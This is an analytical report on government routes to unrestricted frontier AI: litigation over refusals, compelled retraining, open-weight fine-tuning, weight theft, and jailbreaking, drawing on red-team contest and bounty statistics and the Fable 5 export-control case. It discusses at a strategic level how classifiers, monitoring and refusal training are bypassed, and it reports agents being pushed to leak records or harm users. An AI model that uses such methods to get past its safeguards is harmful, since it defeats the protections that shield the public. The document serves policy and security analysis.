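In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. According to AP (2026), the administration then removed the supply-chain labels and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system.

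The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic then produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that many defence software vendors could hide something in an update, so the risk wasn't unique to Anthropic. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

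The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

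This statute covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation because it changes how the product works. The majority accepted that Anthropic may well have had good intentions but considered its motive irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

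The majority's reading could affect every company that sells models to the Pentagon, because it makes refusal training a possible ground for excluding a supplier. A company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to remove refusals before anyone asks. In a similar argument filed in court on October 20, seventeen former national security officials said that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials were supporting Anthropic, but National Law Review, writing for contractors, also reads the ruling very broadly. It suggests that an ordinary software company could become a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

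The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split decision and the conflict over how to read the statute make a rehearing plausible.

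### Dropping the terms or retraining the model

Hegseth carried out the threat to designate Anthropic but did not invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a company to supply a less restricted model. The answer probably depends on whether the government demands the same Claude without the contractual bans or demands that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals.

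The act gives the president two relevant powers. The first lets the government get its order filled before other customers' orders for a product a company already sells. Agencies use it regularly, and nobody in this dispute questions it. The second lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic, the government has hardly used this allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little occasion to set its limits.

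If the government only wanted to remove the contract terms, it would argue that it was ordering an existing product. The model would have the same parameters and abilities, and the law explicitly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Under federal regulations, a company may normally reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government here, though he quotes another legal analyst who says neither side has a "slam dunk".

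Forced retraining would be much harder to defend. A retrained Claude looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The government could cite the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Some federal agencies have also claimed the power to make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, answers that Congress would have granted that power explicitly if it had meant to. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of sweeping claims based on vague statutes.

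Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a better argument for forced retraining, since the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, while the older law used in the Apple cases only fills procedural gaps. But retraining also raises a free speech question that the iPhone cases don't settle. If a company's choices in training a model are editorial choices, an order to remove the model's refusals would force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some such algorithmic choices, though several justices doubted how far the protection goes.

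The two demands would also have different effects. Deleting the contractual bans could take effect the same day, but it wouldn't help with any tasks that Claude's training made it refuse. The rulings don't make clear how often Claude Gov would refuse the two disputed uses on its own.

Retraining would deal with that problem but would take longer, because Anthropic can't edit a deployed Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test before approving. The Pentagon would also be relying on an unwilling company to build the model properly, after telling a court it feared Anthropic might poison an update.

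Because refusal is a crime, a company that received such an order would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat alone can make companies give in, but Anthropic refused two days after hearing it.

When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the act ran only through September 2026, so any order after that would depend on Congress extending it. The act also works only on companies that the United States can reach. A hostile foreign government can't compel Anthropic or OpenAI, although it may have considerable power over AI companies at home.

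### Downloading an open-weight model

A government doesn't have to negotiate with the developer of an open-weight model. It can download the model and retrain it at low cost, which can permanently remove most of its refusals. AISI's testers can jailbreak these models quickly, but retraining is the better option because a jailbreak has to get past the refusals again with each request.

The drawback is that the best open models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Whether that lag matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. Suppose the length of hacking task they can handle doubles every four months (an invented figure). When the best closed model can handle a ten-hour task, a model four months behind can handle a five-hour task, and one seven months behind can handle a task of about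 three hours.

For many purposes a government wouldn't notice that its model lags behind the best ones. A model from last spring can still write phishing emails or sort stolen documents. The lag matters most when attackers are racing defenders to find software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software early. If they succeed, an attacker whose model catches up half a year later will find fewer of those flaws still open. How many fewer depends on how quickly people install the fixes, and they are often slow to do so.

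Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and people who can maintain it, but most states with a serious intelligence service can get both. A hostile government can then use the model for as long as it likes without an AI company seeing its requests, which no other route allows.

### Stealing a closed model

A government could get the frontier model itself by stealing it. If it stole only the parameters, its copy would run without the classifiers and account monitoring, and it could remove the refusal training as it could with any open-weight model.

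The standard public work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at the lowest level to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at the highest. According to the report, no company could reach the highest level at the time, and doing so would probably take help from the national security community. If that is still true, a leading intelligence service that made a particular model its priority would have a reasonable chance of getting it. But the report is more than two years old, and companies have had time and reason to improve.

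Theft is also a bigger undertaking than a jailbreak. The thief has to get into a well-guarded company, copy a very large amount of data without being stopped, and then run the model on suitable hardware. The stolen copy is permanent, but it becomes outdated as newer models are released. If the victim finds out, the thief can expect criminal charges against its staff, perhaps sanctions, and better defences next time. A state might accept those risks for a model that could support its hackers for a year, but taking them for a single answer would make little sense.

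Some companies have tried to imitate part of a model's abilities by asking it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, as Zhipu did with Claude. This doesn't require breaking into the developer's network, but the questions still have to pass through the model's safeguards.

### The alternatives compared with a jailbreak

Nobody has measured these routes side by side, so many of the entries below are rough judgements, especially those for compulsion and theft.

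| | Access from the company | Compulsion | Open-weight model | Theft | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | days or weeks for a trusted agency, over a year for a new relationship | days to drop terms if courts allow it, months to retrain | hours or days | probably months | hours with inside help, perhaps weeks without |
| Cost | from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars | litigation and a hostile supplier | hardware and a small team | a major intelligence operation, plus hardware | a few hundred dollars for a weak model, specialists' time for a strong one |
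| Legality | lawful | disputed | usually lawful | a crime in the company's country | breaks the terms of use, may be a crime |
| Secrecy | the company knows about the access but may not see the use | likely to become public | high | high until someone discovers it | low, since the company holds the logs |
| Quality | full | full if only the terms change, uncertain after retraining | months behind | full | close to full for the best jailbreaks |
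| Durability | as long as the contract | until a court or Congress intervenes | permanent, but ages | permanent, but ages | until the company finds and blocks it |

Speed is perhaps the only one of these measures on which a jailbreak is the best option. Unrestricted access from the company is better for an agency it trusts, and an open-weight model is better for one that values secrecy or plans to work for years. A jailbreak makes sense for a government that can't get such access from any leading company, needs an ability that open models don't yet have, and can't wait a few months for them to catch up. A hostile intelligence service looking for one serious software flaw before a particular operation is in that position. A friendly government rarely is, unless it has fallen out with its supplier.

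### Jailbreaking a model on a classified network

A customer may still have a supplier's model after their relationship breaks down. The Pentagon had Claude running on its systems throughout its dispute with Anthropic, and the California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic can neither see the department's prompts nor change the model.

No public evidence shows that the Pentagon tried to jailbreak Claude, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. An attempt would probably be much easier than jailbreaking the public version. Claude Gov's monitor can't block a reply, and Anthropic can't ban an account for requests it never sees. The Pentagon could try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that worked. Those prompts would keep working until the Pentagon itself installed a new model.

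That leaves refusal training as the only technical obstacle. In OpenAI's tests, about one in twelve jailbreak attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers. Astra is another company's product, but a customer who kept trying at similar odds would very likely succeed. If the department could also alter the model's parameters, it could retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it.

It is unclear what the Pentagon would gain from a jailbreak. Its terms with Anthropic already allowed offensive hacking, which the public model's classifiers strictly limit. The model might also help with surveillance of Americans in response to an ordinary request, because sorting their phone records looks like sorting any others. That request would still break the Pentagon's contract.

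Even if the company's software can't see how the government uses a model, the company may find out from people who talk, including contractors who work between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, so the company evidently learned something about that operation without seeing any prompts. The recorded risk scores could also give the department's own inspectors evidence of what its staff had been doing. If Anthropic found out, it couldn't switch the model off, but it could refuse to supply the next one, and the old model would lose much of its value within a year.

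The same attempt on OpenAI's classified deployment would be riskier, because OpenAI says it runs the classifiers there itself and keeps its own staff involved. They could notice the attempt, and the company could end the contract.

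## Who the outside jailbreakers are and what they have achieved

A government without its own specialists could try to recruit people who already jailbreak commercial models for fame, prizes, research or profit. They have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks, but mostly against easier targets than those a government would care about. Whether they could match AISI's testers depends on how good the best few are, which contest totals barely measure.

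### Individuals and the market for jailbreaks

The best-known individual is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who publicly announces ways past the safeguards on new models, reportedly including Fable 5. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. However, Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. Public announcements leave out failed attempts, so a famous jailbreaker's success rate is unknown.

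Other individuals work together or sell what they find. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a study by Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms. People discover jailbreaks on the forum 4chan, develop them together on the chat service Discord, advertise them on X and sell them on Telegram. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, says jailbreaking was once a niche interest and now has a division of labour. A government could presumably buy from these sellers, but IT Brew gives no prices or success rates, so it is unclear whether the jailbreaks on sale work against a well-defended model.

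The public record probably understates what skilled individuals can do, since some of the best jailbreaks may never appear in it. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't fix the weaknesses before they have used them. The record also leaves out the people a hostile government would most like to hire, because they have working jailbreaks and know how to keep them secret.

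### Academics, companies and nonprofits

Many professional jailbreakers have a background in academic computer science, and some work at a university and a company at the same time. Matt Fredrikson, for example, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Gray Swan, which helps companies secure their AI systems and runs public jailbreaking contests. The companies Irregular and Mindgard also test the security of AI systems, and the nonprofit FAR.AI does similar work.

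Academics need publishable results, and a method that works on many models makes a better paper than one that works on a single difficult model, so their results tend to be broad. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems with one general approach. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful answers from six models. Their prompts for misinformation worked every time on models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80 percent of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models succeeded. Neither result shows that the method would keep a model working through a long hacking task.

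Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses, since frightened customers buy protection, but that doesn't make their findings false. The security company LayerX found a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network and told Anthropic, but the weakness was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. An outsider's discovery can therefore stay useful after the developer knows about it, if fixing the weakness would inconvenience too many legitimate users.

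### What 1.8 million attempts produced

The contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan in March and April 2025 is the largest public measure of what outsiders can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models over about a month. The organisers set the models up as AI agents in 44 simulated jobs, and participants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by getting one that worked as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Participants couldn't see which company's model they were attacking.

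AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, coordinated the judging. An automated judge first ruled on each attack, and participants could appeal to human experts. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded in more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4 percent). They got every model to break its rules repeatedly and produced every kind of violation the organisers had asked for.

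The 3.4 percent success rate is a poor measure of any one person's skill. Suppose a beginner makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds 5 times, while an expert makes 100 and succeeds 30 times. Their combined success rate is 3.2 percent, but the beginner's is 0.5 percent and the expert's is 30 percent. The 3.4 percent figure also pools weak models with strong ones, and an expert may deliberately make many failed attempts to learn how a model behaves. Someone who has found an attack that works can reuse it to win more prizes, which raises the rate without showing any new skill.

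Zou and colleagues also give a success rate of 12.7 percent, but that is per session, and a session can include several attempts. Attacks hidden in outside material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks through direct conversation. A government seeking forbidden help from a model would talk to it directly. The closest category, getting prohibited content by talking to the agent, succeeded in 4.8 percent of sessions.

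The prizes were small for the amount of work. Participants averaged about 900 attempts, and the prize pool was about $86 per person. If each attempt took a minute (an assumed figure), the average participant worked 15 hours for less than $6 an hour. A few winners may have done well, but most people probably entered for the competition, the practice or the reputation.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has offered individuals much more money for a much harder task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced classifiers that the company trains from a written set of rules about what to allow and block. The company had people attack this defence for thousands of hours. An AI grader compared the answers they got with a list of topics a complete answer should cover, and checked whether the answers gave concrete steps.

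Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to test four versions of the defence. Each participant tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. They classed a jailbreak that worked on more than five questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". The top reward, for a universal jailbreak, ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round.

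| Version of the defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | none in the bounty |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | none |

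CNAS cited the final version's result, which came from an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the oldest version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 on average and, if attempts were independent, none about 32 percent of the time. The final version might therefore be no harder to jailbreak universally than the oldest, and the attackers may just have been unlucky. Similarly, at the third version's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 48 percent of the time. The trend over all four versions suggests real progress, but the bounty results can't show that the final version is stronger than the third.

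That matters because, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The jailbreaks that outsiders find may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had got past the oldest version. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of the GPQA science questions correctly without an attack, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other. AISI's universal jailbreaks barely reduced models' accuracy, so a jailbreak that wins an outsider a bounty may be less useful than one from AISI's testers.

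### Why a crowd can fail where a small team succeeds

AISI broke the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.5 in six hours, while Anthropic's crowd spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The models and subjects were different, and companies defend biology better than hacking. But AISI had also broken a model's biology safeguards in a little over seven hours in 2025, so the subject can't fully explain the gap. The company and the date probably matter too, since Anthropic built its final version after AISI's biology result.

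The third version of Anthropic's defence offers the best evidence that results depend on who attempts the jailbreak. The bounty's participants attacked it 569,000 times without finding a universal jailbreak, but the outside experts found some. Both groups faced the same defence, so the experts' skill, tools or working conditions must explain their success, unless they were luckier. The footnote omits the experts' names, their hours and whether they had privileged access. According to the paper, AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI red-teamed various versions, so some of the experts may have come from those organisations.

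Adding up hours from many people is also misleading. If a hypothetical 100 people had shared the 1,736 hours equally, each would have worked for about 17 hours. On the oldest version, people who found universal jailbreaks reported needing 27 hours on average, and the one person who found a universal jailbreak of the second version needed 100 hours. Most of the 100 people would therefore have stopped too early. Many would also have repeated each other's failed attempts, whereas members of a small team can tell each other what failed.

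Some people who join a bounty aren't trying to win it. Anthropic counted only attempts by users who had more than 5 percent of their requests blocked by its classifiers, because it suspected that others were using the free access for something else. It also stopped giving participants API credits, partly to prevent such misuse. The filter removes the most obvious cases, but the remaining participants aren't necessarily experts.

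Anthropic showed the bounty's participants sample questions and how it would grade the answers. AISI's testers had far more inside information when they tested GPT-5.6. Nobody has published a test of how bounty participants would do with the same information.

Another difference is that AISI pays its staff a salary whether or not they find anything, while a bounty hunter who fails gets nothing. If a specialist needs three weeks to try for a $35,000 bounty and has a one in four chance of winning it, the expected reward is $8,750, which is less than three weeks' pay at the $200,000 salary assumed earlier. A specialist with a good job might reasonably ignore the bounty. Someone who does find a universal jailbreak could also keep it or sell it elsewhere, and Anthropic would count them among the people who found nothing.

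A failed bounty therefore shows that a large, mixed crowd couldn't break the defence under those terms, but it is much weaker evidence that a few well-chosen, well-paid people couldn't.

### Whether a few people produce most of the results

If a few people produce most of the good attacks, a government might need to recruit only a handful. The best evidence comes from a later Gray Swan contest, which AISI and several AI companies sponsored. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. The contestants tried to make AI agents harm their users without the users noticing. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 percent.

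Dziemian and colleagues conclude that "a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influence the results". They also found five families of universal attacks, which worked in several scenarios with only small changes in wording. One person had written every attack in each of the four most widely applicable families. The most successful family had 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people contributed to the remaining family, which worked in only three scenarios.

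This is good evidence that one talented person can produce an attack with very wide reach, but weaker evidence that only four people in the contest could have done so. The researchers grouped attacks by similarity of wording, and people who reuse their own text tend to write similar attacks. Two participants who had the same idea but phrased it differently could have ended up in separate groups, or in none.

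Some people can also get more successes than others because they make more attempts. If two people each succeed 3.2 percent of the time, the one who makes 10,000 attempts would expect 320 successes and the one who makes 100 would expect about three. To separate skill from persistence, the organisers could publish each person's success rate against the same model and see whether the same people do best in the next contest.

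For the contest, Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off their classifiers, the safeguard that gives jailbreakers the most trouble, so participants had to overcome only the models' training. A contest winner may have no experience of getting past a system like Anthropic's. Some wins may also have been luck, because each attack had to work only once. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not.

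Total successes would be a poor way to choose recruits, because that measure favors people who attack weak models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model in the contest, and only about 0.5 percent of attempts on it succeeded. The researchers took 44 of the attacks that had beaten it and tried them on the other models, where between 44 and 81 percent worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks they took from those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model, an easy target, worked on Opus 4.5. A person with one success against the strongest model may therefore be more useful to a government than someone with a hundred against weak ones.

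Choosing the right people matters more if talent is rare. Suppose that 5 people in a contest of 500 could break the strongest safeguards. A government that hired five participants at random would have about a 5 percent chance of getting at least one of them. If it could identify all five from their results, it could hire them all for less than the cost of a small office.

A government that wanted to test or attack several companies' products would probably want a few jailbreakers with different specialities rather than a single star. The approaches that worked best differed between agents that write code, agents that operate a computer screen and agents that use other software tools. Only one approach was in the top three for all three kinds of agent. Different families of models also had different weak points.

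AISI and CAISI already have some of what outside jailbreakers could offer. Gray Swan gave both agencies the complete data from the later contest, including the successful attacks, while each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The agencies can study these attacks and try them on new models without hiring anyone. But the companies can use their share to train better defences, so the attacks will probably soon become less useful, and inventing new ones still takes skilled people.

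## The Fable 5 case: a government acts on a jailbreak found by others

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that researchers at another company had found. According to CNAS, no government had used such controls against an AI model before. Officials had about a day to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, and Anthropic disputed their judgement.

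### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about them.

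Reports differ on how the jailbreak came up. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy mentioned it during a call arranged for another purpose. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that a source told Politico Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If the first account is right, the government learned of the jailbreak partly by luck, whereas the second would mean it was using a private company as an informal red team.

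The role of other companies is unclear. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five of them also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Amazon's is the only jailbreak described in detail. Pliny the Liberator's public claim to have broken Fable 5 doesn't seem to have influenced the decision.

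On Friday, June 12, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

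### Eighteen days of controls, nineteen without the model

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington on Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal, according to Herrera and Nolan, but by Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on one. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

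The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public went 19 days without the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the controls' length as 19 days, which is correct only if both the first and last days are included.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Some users soon complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

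### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Anthropic gave its side on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The fullest account from a named person on the administration's side is a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Unnamed officials supplied most of the rest.

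| | Anthropic | The administration |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the government had given it only "verbal evidence" | a report from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides |
| Severity | a potential narrow jailbreak, with results that other public models could match | a bypass that gave access to dangerous hacking abilities |
| Warning | 90 minutes to withdraw the models, with no details of the threat | hours of requests before the order |
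| Anthropic's response | an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding | "Dario refused" to fix the jailbreak or remove the model |
| Published later | results from other models, a list of what its classifiers should block and a draft severity scale | apparently no technical assessment |

Anthropic's phrase "verbal evidence" refers only to what the government had given it. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had something to examine even though Lutnick's letter gave no details.

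Anthropic's description of the jailbreak also changed somewhat. Its first statement mentioned a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but not the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic disclosed that code on June 30 and called the whole episode routine defensive work. But the list it published soon afterwards puts developing exploits under "high-risk dual use", which Fable's classifiers are meant to block. By that classification, the safeguards failed to block some of what they were meant to.

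The failure probably gave attackers very little, though. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Outsiders could check this claim if they had Amazon's report, but Amazon says it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

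One outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, read the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she isn't fully independent. But her description largely matches Anthropic's later one, and she has long experience with programmes for reporting software flaws.

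The administration's strongest argument is that if Amazon could find one gap within three days of the release, a hostile state might find a bigger one and reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Whether that follows depends on how common small gaps are in good safeguards.

Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Fable's safeguards are badly flawed, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak in bad safeguards 95 percent of the time. If testers would find one in good safeguards only 5 percent of the time, Amazon's report should raise the official's estimate to about 83 percent. If they would find one in good safeguards 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 28 percent. These figures are invented, but Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks, and most security researchers would probably put the rate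 for good safeguards closer to 60 percent than to 5.

### The trouble that began before Amazon called

Amazon's report reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and officials approved the list. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more organisations had already received access. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China.

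According to one official, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency then pushed for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the Korean company and hadn't withheld the name. The same person said the government first threatened export controls on the Friday after Amazon's report.

This history helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak of Fable 5 triggered the order, but it was probably only part of the reason for it. The jailbreak gave little evidence about whether the organisations with access to Mythos were trustworthy, yet the government reportedly made a full account of who had received Mythos one of its conditions for lifting the controls.

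Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions may also have made compromise harder. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). No public evidence settles the question.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can get past

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted that Anthropic build safeguards for Fable 5 that users couldn't bypass. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to press accounts, and the demand doesn't appear in any published government document. An official quoted in The Spokesman-Review described a similar condition, that Anthropic strengthen Fable's protections to prevent jailbreaks.

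Many AI security experts told reporters that all current models are vulnerable to some jailbreaks and that nobody knows how to fix this. Stricter filters also block requests from defenders, and Moussouris argues that every AI model needs to be able to help defenders find flaws. Nobody could verify that a company had met the demand, because testers can't try every possible request.

The fix that ended the dispute fell well short of the reported demand. If exactly 1 percent of attempts still got through and each was independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 70 tries. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help with an attack, which makes the gap less serious. But the government lifted the controls on a model that the company still described as imperfectly protected. By then the government apparently wanted something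 more practical, which was for Anthropic to block the known technique and let CAISI check the safeguards.

More than a hundred security experts had asked the administration to reverse the order, according to the technology news site Techzine. They said governments should use security research to improve products rather than to ban them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the first to sign, said, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." The order may also discourage researchers from reporting minor findings, since a report could take a widely used product off the market, and encourage competitors to exaggerate such findings.

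### Why GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing. The US government did not impose similar controls, even though these jailbreaks were much broader than the one Amazon reported.

Officials don't seem to have explained this decision, but in June one gave Axios a general reason for treating Anthropic differently. The official said other companies' models were less capable than Mythos, so the administration didn't regard them as national security threats. Any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first, the official said, so that the government could prepare its own defences.

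A capability threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need scrutiny, but a poor way to judge a particular jailbreak. AISI's jailbreaks gave users broad access to Sol's hacking abilities, while Amazon's apparently got nothing from Fable 5 that GPT-5.5 couldn't provide. Sol therefore looks like the worse case judging by what testers had obtained. But officials seem to have been asking what a better jailbreak might obtain later, and by that measure Fable looks worse.

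The timing also differed: OpenAI had a chance to block AISI's jailbreaks before release, whereas Amazon's finding reached the White House after Fable 5 was released. But Anthropic had also worked with American and British government testers before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

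Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing it. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A regulator can reasonably care how quickly a company responds, because a slow response gives attackers more time. But a regulator applying this standard can punish a company that, instead of complying, correctly argues that the problem is minor.

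Another official complained that Anthropic hadn't followed a voluntary testing regime created by an executive order. President Trump had signed that executive order only on June 2, and it gave officials 60 days, until around August 1, to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. The Fable order came well before that deadline, so Anthropic could hardly have known exactly what the finished regime would require.

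### Who could check the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers weren't typical outsiders. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and was among the first companies to receive Mythos in April, so its researchers may have known the technology well. The case shows that a government can learn of a jailbreak from a large company with its own testers, but it provides little evidence about what an independent hobbyist could have found.

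A White House official told Politico that the administration had run the findings past the National Security Agency before the order and felt it had "proof". This could mean that the agency's staff reproduced the jailbreak on Fable 5, or only that they read Amazon's report and found it believable. Either way, proof that the technique worked wouldn't have shown how much it helped an attacker. Finding that out required trying the same tasks on other models.

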